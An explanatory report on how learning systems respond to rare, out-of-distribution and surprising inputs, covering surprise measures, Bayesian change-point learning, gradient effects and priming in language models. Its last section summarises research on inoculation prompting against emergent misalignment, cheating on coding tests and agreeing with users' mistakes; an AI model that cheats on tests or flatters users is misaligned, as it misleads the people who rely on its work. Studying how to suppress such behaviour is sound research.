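# How learning systems respond to rare and out-of-distribution inputs

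## What counts as a rare, unfamiliar or surprising input

Machine-learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They work best on inputs that resemble most of those examples. Unusual inputs cause trouble both during training, when they tend to change the system most, and afterwards, when its answers to them are least reliable. Engineers have many ways of damping the effect of these inputs on training, or of discouraging unlikely behaviour more generally. A system trained this way might become too rigid to respond when something new matters. Whether it does depends on what "unusual", "damping" and "rigid" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

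### A small classifier

For example, the developers of a program that sorts pet photos into cats and dogs might collect 10,000 labeled photos. The training distribution is the process that determines which animals, cameras and backgrounds appear in those photos, and how often. The program, called a classifier, is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given a photo, it outputs a predicted probability for each label, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog".

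Training uses a score, called the loss, for how bad a prediction was. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In a gradient step, the training program takes a handful of photos, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the model gave a photo of a hairless cat a probability of only 0.10 for "cat", one step on that photo might raise it to 0.12. Thousands of such steps, over all the photos, produce the finished classifier. In general, an update is any change that an observation causes in a model's parameters or beliefs.

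### Rare inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

Suppose three of the 10,000 photos show hairless cats. A photo of one is then a rare input, because the training distribution only occasionally produces one. A photo of an airplane is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which means it comes from a source that the training data did not cover.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to illustrate the difference between rare and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A car built for Europe may encounter a European sign that appears in only a few of its training images, or a Chinese sign, which its makers didn't plan for. Confusingly, Hodge and colleagues also count the rare European sign as OOD if the model failed to learn it. This usage suits safety engineers, who care about every gap in a model's competence,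 but it hides a practical difference. Training could make better use of the few images of the rare sign, while the data contains no images of the Chinese sign.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the standard correction for a mismatch between training and use. The correction weights each training example by how probable such an input is in use, divided by how probable it was in training. A kind of photo that made up 1 in 10,000 training examples and makes up 1 in 100 in use gets a weight of 100. If its probability in training was zero, the weight would be infinite and the correction can't be applied.

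Many datasets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. A model that ignored all of them would therefore ignore a good part of its task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adopts a formal version in which each class is a mixture of subpopulations whose frequencies fall off roughly as a power law. For example, the class "cat" would contain a few very common kinds of cat photo and many uncommon ones.

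Which distribution an input is "out of" is partly a choice. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), another survey, the definition depends on the application, and most researchers in the field use the term more for inputs from new classes, like the airplane, than for familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Being OOD is also different from being difficult for the model to classify. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. The same classifier can be uncertain about an ambiguous photo from the distribution it was trained on.

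### When the whole distribution shifts

Distribution shift is an overall difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, so a single odd photo is not enough to show it. Textbooks usually classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. The examples here are from Dive into Deep Learning.

| Shift | What changes | What holds still | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
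| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The right label for any given input | Training photos of cats and dogs, then cartoons of them |
| Label shift | How common each label is | What inputs with that label look like | A disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given input | Possibly everything else | The name for a soft drink differs between US regions |

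Some such assumption about what stays the same is unavoidable. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped but the photos didn't change, no method could detect the swap from the photos alone.

A shift can happen without any OOD input. If the classifier's owners start selling it to breeders of hairless cats, a rare input becomes a common one, and a weakness that barely affected test results now causes many errors. Collecting more data of the old kind is a poor defence. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that a larger training set alone cannot close the gap, because real-life data always contain unseen cases and keep changing.

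### Surprise, in bits

In this report, surprise means the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what it then observed, or −log p. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome with p = 0.5 has 1 bit of surprise, and one with p = 0.001 has about 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so the second outcome is 500 times less likely than the first but only about ten times as surprising. Apart from the base of the logarithm, surprise is the same quantity as the classifier's loss on a single photo.

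Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collected 18 definitions from neuroscience and related fields and found no consensus. The −log p version, which they call Shannon surprise, is the one that connects directly to how models train, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticizes it for conflating improbability with gain in knowledge. If a coin known to be fair is tossed ten times, whatever exact sequence comes up had a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits of surprise, yet an observer learns nothing about the coin.

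The pet classifier predicts labels, so its surprise measures how unexpected a label was, given the photo. A very rare photo can therefore produce very little surprise, as with an exotic breed that still looks like a cat. Surprise can't be computed at all without a label, so it can't flag an unlabeled photo of an airplane that the classifier confidently calls a dog. A language model, by contrast, predicts the next piece of text and then receives it, so strange text does produce high surprise.

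### An error, a rare case or a change

If an image classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 for a training photo labelled "dog", the label has a surprise of about 10 bits. There are at least three possible explanations. Someone may have mislabelled a cat, in which case it is best to discount or correct the example. The animal may be a very unusual dog, in which case the classifier should learn it, ideally from more photos like it, without revising its view of ordinary dogs. Or the labels may have started to mean something different, in which case much of what the classifier learned is out of date and it should change a lot, quickly.

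The size of the surprise does not distinguish these explanations. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested the first two directly in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*. They built image datasets in which 20% of the examples had scrambled labels, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical, and tracked the probability that a network gave to each example's label. With plain training, the probabilities for scrambled and atypical examples fell into the same low range, and by the end they could not be used to separate the two groups. Additional information did separate them. When the researchers added flipped and cropped copies of the images with the most uncertain predictions, the probabilities rose for the atypical examples and stayed near the bottom for the scrambled ones. A common cleaning rule, which accepts low-loss examples and treats the rest as suspect, has the same problem. *Robust Long-Tailed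 Learning under Label Noise* (2021) reports that networks learn the common classes first, so correctly labelled examples of rare classes look like mistakes.

People learn more from a surprising input when it signals a change than when it is a fluke. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), participants moved a shield around a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon. In some blocks, the cannon held its aim for a while and then jumped to a new one, so a shot from an unexpected direction meant the aim had changed. In others, the aim drifted slowly and an occasional shot landed at random, which did not help predict the next one. Participants moved the shield much further after a surprising shot in the first setting than in the second. The direction of surprise's effect on learning depended on the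 setting, so there was no consistent effect across the two. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports the same pattern for extreme errors in a newer experiment.

Participants had practised with the cannon in view, so they had some idea whether surprising observations were outliers or signs of change. Software often has no such help. In *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025), standard detectors mistook frequent outliers for abrupt change and reset the model needlessly. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat an observation as a sign of change if a learner that had discarded its current beliefs and started afresh would have considered it much more likely, a comparison that −log p does not include.

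Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, which more data cannot reduce. D'souza and colleagues associate atypical examples with epistemic uncertainty and scrambled labels with aleatoric uncertainty, though *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently. For OOD inputs, "more data" has to mean data from outside the region already sampled, as a case in Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) illustrates. All the training data come from region A, where labels are coin flips, while every label in region B equals one hidden bit. A million more examples from A would not reduce the uncertainty of a prediction about B, but one example from B would remove it.

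### What the input does in training and in use

During training, an unusual photo makes a lasting change to the weights. In use, most systems have fixed weights, so the photo produces a probability but doesn't change how the system processes the next one. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a company that trains a detector for a smart cat door, ships it, and normally never updates it again. Dupoux and colleagues write that once deployed, AI models "learn essentially *nothing*". Chatbots can seem to learn because earlier parts of a conversation are part of the input and so affect later answers. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic explainer, notes that a user doesn't change the model just by praising an answer.

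A growing number of systems are exceptions. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, describes a language model that updates some of its weights as it processes text, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys systems that keep learning after release.

If a deployed model's weights are fixed, users' corrections in one conversation cannot change how it responds in another, whatever its training penalised. So if it repeats the same mistake all day across separate conversations, that is not evidence that it is rigid.

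### The claim, and what would count as rigidity

The claim to be tested is that penalising unusual inputs makes models rigid. "Penalising" covers at least four different things that training can do:

1. Reduce an example's influence. Developers drop suspect examples, give them less weight, or cap the size of the gradient step.
2. Reduce an output's probability. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes responses that score badly less likely to recur.
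3. Reduce sensitivity to input changes. The model learns to hold its answer steady when someone alters the input slightly, usually as a defence against deliberate tampering.
4. Reduce confidence. Training pushes predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, or rewards abstention, which means declining to answer.

Limits on influence, penalties on outputs and penalties on confidence share a name but do different things. Only a limit on influence directly restricts how much an unusual training example affects the model. A penalty on outputs may have nothing to do with unusual inputs, since an ordinary question can get a rare answer. A penalty on confidence could plausibly make a model less rigid, because it leaves some probability on answers the model would otherwise rule out.

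"Rigidity" also covers several different things. One form is narrowed outputs, where the model no longer produces useful responses that it once gave some probability. For example, a coding model that used to try five approaches to a problem might now try only one, so it has no alternative when that approach fails.

Another fault is excessive invariance, where the output stays the same although the input has changed in a way that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that image networks have this fault as well as the better-known opposite one, oversensitivity to changes that do not matter. Reducing one can worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that current defences cannot prevent both, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded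 Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found more excessive invariance in classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations than in undefended ones. The claimed tradeoff therefore has some support, at least for penalties on sensitivity.

Loss of plasticity means that, after long training, a network learns new data less well than it did earlier. It differs from forgetting, which is the loss of what the network has already learned. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measure plasticity loss by pausing the main training at intervals, training a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language absent from the main training, and recording how fast the loss falls. Plasticity loss appears only when training resumes, so questioning a finished model cannot reveal it, whereas a model with fixed weights can show both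 narrowed outputs and excessive invariance.

Lower accuracy on rare cases and overconfidence are often confused with rigidity. Lower accuracy may mean only that a model had five pictures of a sign and needed fifty, and it may learn the sign easily once it has the other forty-five. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A classifier that reports 99% confidence on a thousand photos and gets 800 right is badly calibrated, but it may still learn readily from new photos. A model stuck on a single answer can still report accurately that the answer is right 60% of the time. A penalty that causes lower accuracy or overconfidence may be a bad one, but neither failure alone shows that the penalty made the model rigid.

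## How strongly an ideal learner should respond to surprise

Calling a learner rigid implies that it should have changed more than it did. For simple worlds, probability theory gives the right amount of change. An ideal learner starts with correct assumptions about how its observations arise and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Neural networks don't work quite like this, but the ideal gives a standard for judging rules that amplify or damp the effect of surprising data.

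### The error-driven rule

Suppose a friend leaves the office at five each day and walks to a café, and a learner wants to predict how many minutes the walk will take. A simple method is the error-driven rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the observed time minus the estimate. If the estimate was 40 minutes, the walk took 30 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 39. With a learning rate of 1, the new estimate would equal the latest observation, and with a rate of 0 the estimate would not change. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, note that the rule requires little memory, because the learner has to remember only one number. Neural networks also learn from their errors, but their gradient rule adjusts many weights instead of a single estimate.

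The best learning rate depends on how much the learner already knows. The first walk should count for a lot and the hundredth for very little. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, turns this into a formula. In the version that Piray and Daw (2021) use in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, it is:

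learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the learner's uncertainty about the true average, v is how much that average drifts between observations, and s is how much individual observations scatter around it. All three are variances, or squared spreads. After each observation, the uncertainty shrinks to (1 − learning rate) × (w + v). Engineers call this learning rate the Kalman gain.

For example, say the learner initially expects an average walk of 30 minutes, give or take 15, and knows that single walks vary by about 5 minutes. The variances are 225 and 25. If the average never drifts, the learning rate is 225/250, or 0.9, on the first walk, 0.47 on the second, and 0.08 by the thirteenth. If the average drifts by about a minute a day, the rate settles near 0.18 instead of falling further, because old observations slowly go out of date.

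*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* replaces the constant learning rate of a classic model of conditioning with a separate gain for each stimulus, so a learner can update quickly on a cue it has rarely encountered and hardly at all on a familiar one. Uncertainty about what was observed, by contrast, lowers the gain. In an example from Bruckner and colleagues, someone eats a pastry without being sure which of two similar kinds it is. That person should learn less from the taste because they might attribute it to the wrong kind.

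The gain is the fraction of the prediction error by which the learner adjusts its estimate, and it does not depend on today's error. An error of 20 minutes therefore moves the estimate twice as far as an error of 10. When the world drifts gradually and noise is ordinary, an ideal learner should respond to surprise only in proportion to its size. This no longer holds if sudden events can occur.

### When the world can change suddenly

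Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, imagine that a new bridge opens on the friend's route, so the average walking time jumps to a new value and stays there. In their model, such a change happens each day with a small probability p_c. When it does, the new average comes from the same broad distribution that described the learner's belief before any walks. Otherwise the average stays the same. The ideal update follows from these assumptions in four steps.

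1. Before today's walk, the learner allows for both possibilities. It gives weight 1 − p_c to its current belief and weight p_c to its initial belief.
2. After the walk, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the belief in question gave to the observed time. The weights become (1 − p_c) × P_current and p_c × P_initial.
3. The learner also updates each belief on the new observation. If nothing changed, this is ordinary updating, which combines today's walk with all the earlier ones. If the route changed, it is a restart, which combines today's walk with the initial belief and discards the rest.
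4. The two weights have to add up to 1, so the learner divides each by their sum. The restart's share, γ, is then p_c × P_initial divided by the sum. Dividing top and bottom by (1 − p_c) × P_current gives:

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where S = P_initial / P_current and m = p_c / (1 − p_c)

The new belief is (1 − γ) × ordinary update + γ × restart. Before the walk, the odds of a change are m. The walk multiplies those odds by S, which Liakoni and colleagues call the Bayes Factor Surprise, and γ is the resulting probability that a change has just happened.

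Suppose the learner's estimate after twelve walks is 40 minutes, and today's walk takes 25. With the variances above, S is 20. Ordinary updating would put the estimate at 38.9 minutes, and a restart would put it at 25.5. If p_c is 0.05, γ is about 0.51, so the learner should give slightly more weight to the restart than to the ordinary update, which makes the new estimate 32.0 minutes. If p_c is 0.001, γ is only about 0.02, and the new estimate is 38.6 minutes. A learner that barely responds to a startling observation may therefore be right, if it has good reason to think that the world seldom changes.

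According to *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, when the evidence for a change is strong, an ideal learner's learning rate rises toward 1 whatever it was before. So even a long-trained ideal learner, which responds slowly to ordinary noise, can learn quickly after a change.

S can also rank observations differently from surprise measured as −log p. Walks of 55 and 25 minutes are both 15 minutes from the estimate of 40, and they are equally improbable under the current belief. But the initial belief was centred on 30, so the long walk was less probable under it than the short one. With p_c at 0.05, the long walk is therefore about 0.6 bits more surprising overall, yet its S is lower, at 6, and its γ is 0.24. Starting afresh helps less when the initial belief also fits the observation poorly.

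### When the surprise is a one-off

If the route instead never changes, but on some days the friend gets a lift or stops to talk, those days' times contain no information about tomorrow's. Liakoni and colleagues point out that the same S and γ apply here, except that γ becomes the weight on ignoring the observation. Nassar and colleagues similarly find that the learning rate in their task is the Kalman gain multiplied by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the probability that the observation was an outlier, so the learning rate approaches 0 as Ω approaches 1.

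The table below applies these formulas to four possible walks. The estimate always starts at 40 minutes, and the probability of a change or a one-off is 0.05. One-off times have the same broad spread as the initial belief, so S and γ are identical in the last two columns.

| Today's walk | S | Fall in estimate, neither changes nor one-offs | Fall in estimate, sudden changes | Fall in estimate, one-offs |
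|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 min | 0.5 | 0.4 min | 0.5 min | 0.4 min |
| 30 min | 2.1 | 0.8 min | 1.7 min | 0.7 min |
| 25 min | 20 | 1.1 min | 8.0 min | 0.6 min |
| 20 min | 436 | 1.5 min | 18.3 min | 0.1 min |

An ideal learner should respond to small errors in almost the same way in all three worlds, but to large errors in completely different ways. In the world of one-offs, the most extreme walk should move the estimate less than a mildly unusual one does, because the learner can be nearly certain that the extreme walk is irrelevant.

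Real environments usually contain both lasting changes and one-offs, so a learner needs the next few observations to tell which has occurred. If a new bridge shortened today's walk, tomorrow's will probably be short too, but if the walker got a lift, it will probably take about 40 minutes again. Piray and Daw use a related clue to distinguish gradual drift from noise. Both make observations more variable, but drift makes successive observations more alike, while noise makes them less alike. In simulations, their model inferred the amount of each from the observations alone.

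They also disabled parts of the model. Without the part that estimates noise, the model treated noise as drift and learned too fast. They propose that this explains some findings on anxiety. Without the part that estimates drift, it treated drift as noise and learned too slowly, which they compare with the effects of damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional learning. These clinical interpretations are hypotheses, but the simulations show that a learner that can't represent one source of surprise will attribute it to another and so get its learning rate wrong.

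### Experiments with people

People can respond differently to lasting changes and one-off outliers, at least when someone explains the situation to them. In the cannon experiment by Nassar and colleagues, 39 participants made 240 predictions in each of two conditions. Each trial had a 14% chance of a new aim (a change point) in one condition and of a stray shot (an oddball) in the other. The researchers estimated what fraction of the prediction error each participant moved the shield by, and how surprise altered that fraction. The coefficient for surprise raising learning in the change-point condition and lowering it in the oddball condition was 0.71 (t = 9.9), compared with 0.03 for surprise regardless of condition.

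They also recorded brain activity. The P300, an electrical response that peaks a few tenths of a second after an unexpected event, grew after both kinds of surprise. A larger P300 accompanied more learning when the aim could jump and less learning when shots could stray. The P300 therefore looks like a signal of surprise whose effect on learning depends on context. The researchers found no electrical signal that tracked the amount of learning in the same way in both conditions.

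*Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, a preregistered experiment from August 2026, replicated the behavioural pattern with colours. On each trial, 63 participants briefly saw two coloured patches, reproduced the colours from memory and predicted the next pair. Each condition had 120 trials, and each patch had a 15% chance per trial of a change point or an oddball. The reversal between change points and oddballs had an effect size of d = 1.22, meaning that the average effect was 1.22 times its standard deviation across participants. The cannon experiment's t-value implies a d of about 1.6. Both effects are large, but many participants in the colour experiment behaved much the same in both conditions.

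Participants reproduced each colour before predicting the next, so the experiment also measured perception separately from learning. Their reproductions were usually biased toward the colour they had expected. This bias was weaker for surprising colours, by about the same amount in both conditions. Participants evidently registered the oddballs but did not generalise from them. A small update is therefore poor evidence of excessive invariance, because a learner may respond correctly to an unusual input and still have good reason not to learn from it.

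Both experiments come from Matthew Nassar's group at Brown University, and neither tested whether people could work out from the data alone which kind of surprise they were seeing.

Foucault and Meyniel (2024) separated the effect of surprise from that of uncertainty in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*. They had 96 people track two hidden quantities that occasionally jumped: the position of a snowball thrower and the proportion of blue on a wheel that produced blue or yellow dots. Participants moved a slider as each observation arrived, every 1.5 seconds, so the researchers could calculate a learning rate for every observation without assuming a particular model of learning.

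After a jump in position, the learning rate rose almost to 1 at the first new snowball and then fell back. After a jump in the proportion of blue dots, it rose gradually and was still above its usual level eight dots later. The researchers estimated how strongly each participant's learning rate followed two quantities from an ideal learner, the probability that a change had just happened and the uncertainty before the observation. The average weights were 0.43 for change probability and 0.14 for uncertainty in the position task, and 0.07 and 0.15 in the proportion task. Both influences were statistically significant in both tasks, so neither surprise nor uncertainty alone accounts for how fast people learned.

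The Bayes Factor Surprise helps explain the difference. If a learner thinks the wheel is 90% blue, a yellow dot has a probability of 0.1. If all proportions are equally likely after a change, a yellow dot would have a probability of 0.5, so S is only 5, whereas a snowball's position can give an S in the hundreds. A single dot carries so little information that a learner has to accumulate several mild surprises, becoming less certain of its old estimate as it does. A rule that responds only to extreme individual observations would miss this kind of change.

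### What a fixed rule gives up

A learner should amplify surprising data if surprises usually signal change, and damp it if they are usually errors or flukes. After a 20-minute walk, the estimate should fall by 18.3 minutes in the first of these worlds and by 0.1 minutes in the second, as the table shows, so no fixed response to the size of the error is right in both. Limiting an example's influence therefore brings a learner closer to the ideal where surprises are mostly flukes, but makes it too slow where they tend to mark lasting changes.

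A cap on the error, as in some robust losses used in machine learning, can slow learning after a real change. Suppose the learner has a fixed learning rate of 0.076 and treats any error above 10 minutes as 10. A new bridge cuts every walk from 40 minutes to 20. The learner's estimate takes about 13 days to fall to 30. Without the cap it would take about nine, so much of the delay comes from the low learning rate. The ideal learner for a world of sudden changes is at 22 minutes after one walk. The capped learner's ability to learn hasn't deteriorated, although its slowness resembles loss of plasticity. Raising its learning rate and cap would speed it up immediately.

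A learner that ignores surprise and keeps a constant learning rate trades speed against accuracy. Liakoni and colleagues simulated such a learner alongside several that adapt to surprise, and tuned each one to its environment. The constant-rate learner could respond quickly after a change or stay accurate during stable periods, but no single setting achieved both. Foucault and Meyniel illustrate the same problem, showing that fixed-rate estimates lag after a jump and fluctuate with the noise when nothing has changed.

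One weakness of adaptive learners is that they need a reasonable estimate of how often change happens. In further simulations, Liakoni and colleagues tuned learners for one rate of change and tested them at others. With little noise and an assumed change probability of 0.004, all the learners performed much worse when changes were more frequent than assumed. With heavy noise and an assumed probability of 0.04, the constant-rate learner beat most of the adaptive ones when changes were rarer than assumed. Tuning had made it average nearly all its observations, so the wrong assumption hardly affected it.

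Even a well-timed restart can discard a useful estimate. If the bridge closes for repairs, the friend goes back to the old route and the walk takes 40 minutes again. The model doesn't store estimates for earlier routes, so it has to relearn that time, while a learner that had stored the old estimate could reuse it.

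## How gradient training and optimisers weigh a rare example

An ideal learner works out whether a surprise is probably an error, a fluke or a lasting change before deciding how much to learn from it. Standard neural-network training doesn't include this step. How far an example moves the weights depends on the gradient of the loss and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

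### The gradient on a logit

The last layer of a classifier or language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible output. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If the correct output is c, the loss is −ln p_c, which equals ln Σ exp(z_j) − z_c. The gradient comes from differentiating this with respect to one logit, z_k. The first term gives exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), which is p_k again. The second gives −1 if k is the correct output and 0 otherwise. So:

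gradient on logit k = p_k − y_k

Here y_k is 1 for the correct output and 0 for all the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the correct logit by the learning rate times 1 − p and lowers every other logit by the learning rate times its own probability. This is the error-driven rule again, with a probability in place of a walking time. Reinforcement learning often multiplies the same gradient by a measure of reward.

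If the model gave the correct output a probability of 0.001, the push on that output's logit is 0.999. If it gave 0.9, the push is 0.1, about a tenth as strong. The surprise, which is the loss, differs much more, at 10 bits against 0.15. The loss has no upper limit, but the push can never exceed 1, so for a one-in-a-million output the loss doubles to 20 bits while the push barely changes.

That ceiling does not apply to the gradient on the weights feeding a logit, which is p − y multiplied by the activity coming into the layer. An example that produces unusually strong activity inside the network can therefore still produce an unusually large gradient.

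Strong pushes for rare outputs are necessary. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a token makes up 1 in 1,000 of the tokens in the data, and the model has learned only this frequency, so it always gives the token a probability of 0.001. Over 1,000 predictions, the token is wrong 999 times, and each time its logit gets a push of 0.001 downwards. Once, it is right, and its logit gets a push of 0.999 upwards. The totals cancel. In general, if the token's true frequency is q, the average push is:

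q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

The logit stops drifting when p = q. Plain gradient descent reaches the right probability because it allows a rare example to change the logit strongly. If developers halve the weight of every example in which this token is the target, p settles at about q/2 instead. Limiting the examples' influence in this way helps if half of them are mistakes, but if they are all genuine, the model will underestimate the probability of a rare outcome.

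### What one surprising text does to a language model

The same weights help produce many different outputs, so training on one sentence also changes the model's answers to other prompts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measured this side effect with 1,320 short texts written by another model. Each text used one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". Some texts stated plain facts, while others were fantastical stories or shuffled words. In one story, hurricanes are popular gathering places and the colour of joy is vermilion.

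Every text had its own experiment. The researchers trained a language model on ordinary data in minibatches of eight, meaning that each gradient step used eight examples. For 20 consecutive minibatches, or 40 when the ordinary data came from Wikipedia, they replaced one of the eight examples with the chosen text. Afterwards they gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". A model that had trained on the hurricane story was now more likely to continue with "vermilion", and it did the same for sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and score it as:

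priming score = average over openings of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

The probability that the model gave to the keyword in its original text before training predicted priming better than the seven other pre-training measurements compared, which included the text's length and its overall loss. There was very little priming when this probability was above about 0.001, and often a lot when it was below. The pattern appeared in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. All 110 texts for a keyword shared the same openings and therefore the same starting probabilities, so dividing by small numbers doesn't explain the pattern. Three presentations of a text, 20 minibatches apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

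The logit gradient only partly explains this. A keyword with a probability of 0.001 and one with 0.00001 get almost the same first push, but the less likely keyword's logit has further to rise, so its push stays near full strength for more steps. Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, in which memorising a surprising text takes a larger change to the model, and a larger change affects other outputs more. Priming and memorisation rose together over the first five steps in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and the researchers say they still do not understand the mechanism. The relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker when they put the texts in the prompt instead of the training data.

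They also found two remedies, which typically reduced priming by 50% to 95%. The first rewrites the text so that it leads up to the surprising word. For example, the new version describes a ripe banana as bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original text. Other kinds of rewriting helped less. Since this method keeps the content and mainly changes how surprising the word is, the result is good evidence that surprise causes priming.

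The second remedy is to train on the text and then undo the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact. The model also predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Sun and colleagues suggest that this remedy is related to the clipping that some developers use to protect privacy.

Undoing the largest changes limited the text's influence, and the model still learned the text. However, the memorisation score covers only the keyword in its original context, and a model that can recall a new fact only in its original sentence has not gained much. Sun and colleagues point out that priming is sometimes useful generalisation, so a 96% reduction may remove some spread that a developer would want to keep.

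### Rare examples that pull in opposite directions

An example can have a large gradient at every step without moving the network far overall if other examples have opposing gradients. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found such examples by recording the loss on every training image and selecting the images whose loss rose or fell most in a single step. These images usually formed pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels.

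One pair consisted of planes against a bright blue sky and other things against a bright blue sky. According to Rosenfeld and Risteski, training on such a pair goes roughly as follows:

1. Early on, the network can't tell a bird from a plane, but it can easily detect a blue background. Since most photos with one show planes, it learns to predict "plane" whenever there is sky.
2. The planes pull the weights towards a stronger link between sky and "plane", and the birds pull towards a weaker one. The network settles where the two pulls balance.
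3. Further training makes the network more sensitive to its features, including sky. A step of the same size now changes its outputs more, so it overshoots. One step makes everything with sky look like a plane, and the next reverses this.
4. The losses on the two groups swing in opposite directions, further each time, until the average loss spikes. The network then either weakens its sky feature or jumps to a quite different setting of the weights.

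Most images contain little sky, so the average loss hides the early swings. Language models behave similarly. One opposing pair in text consists of passages where a colon comes before "the" and passages where a colon comes before a line break.

The swings may be useful. The network's response to sky kept growing when the researchers used a learning rate too small to start the swings, but with an ordinary learning rate it slowly declined once the swings had begun. The researchers suggest that the instability discourages a network from relying on easy features that may not generalise. If so, discarding the outliers could leave a shortcut in place, because the birds are the examples that contradict "sky means plane".

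Rosenfeld and Risteski also tested a way to limit the strongest pulls without removing any example. They modified gradient descent to take a fixed-size step for any weight whose gradient exceeds a threshold. This version matched Adam, the popular optimiser described below, on two image networks and in the early training of GPT-2, a language model. On the image networks, the limit applied to only 10–25% of the weights at each step and did not slow learning.

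### Making the surprising part expected

Sun and colleagues made a text less surprising by rewriting it. Inoculation prompting instead changes the instructions that come before the training answers and keeps the answers the same. Developers use it during fine-tuning, when they train an existing model further on a narrower set of examples.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and it learned both habits. When they instead added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

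Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The same method, here training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced this on three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The logit gradient suggests why this could work. If the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, 1 − p is small for the Spanish words, and training has little reason to make the model speak Spanish in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the effect of an instruction on a given answer as:

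log p(answer, with the instruction) − log p(answer, without it)

The instruction removes this amount of surprise. According to that analysis, the remaining update does not need to encode the trait, because the prompt already accounts for it.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea by creating expectations from scratch. They first trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, using one of these two sentences as the instruction. "You are Bob" suppressed the general habit of speaking Spanish about as well as an explicit mention of Spanish did, even though the name had no link to Spanish before the first stage. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

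Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently, provide more evidence in *Inoculation Prompting*. They used data that taught models to cheat on coding tests, agree with users' mistakes, rely on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, or write toxic replies. Instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one exception, none of the instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat, yet training with them still reduced cheating. The instructions may have made cheating more likely without making it common enough to observe, but the experiment doesn't show this.

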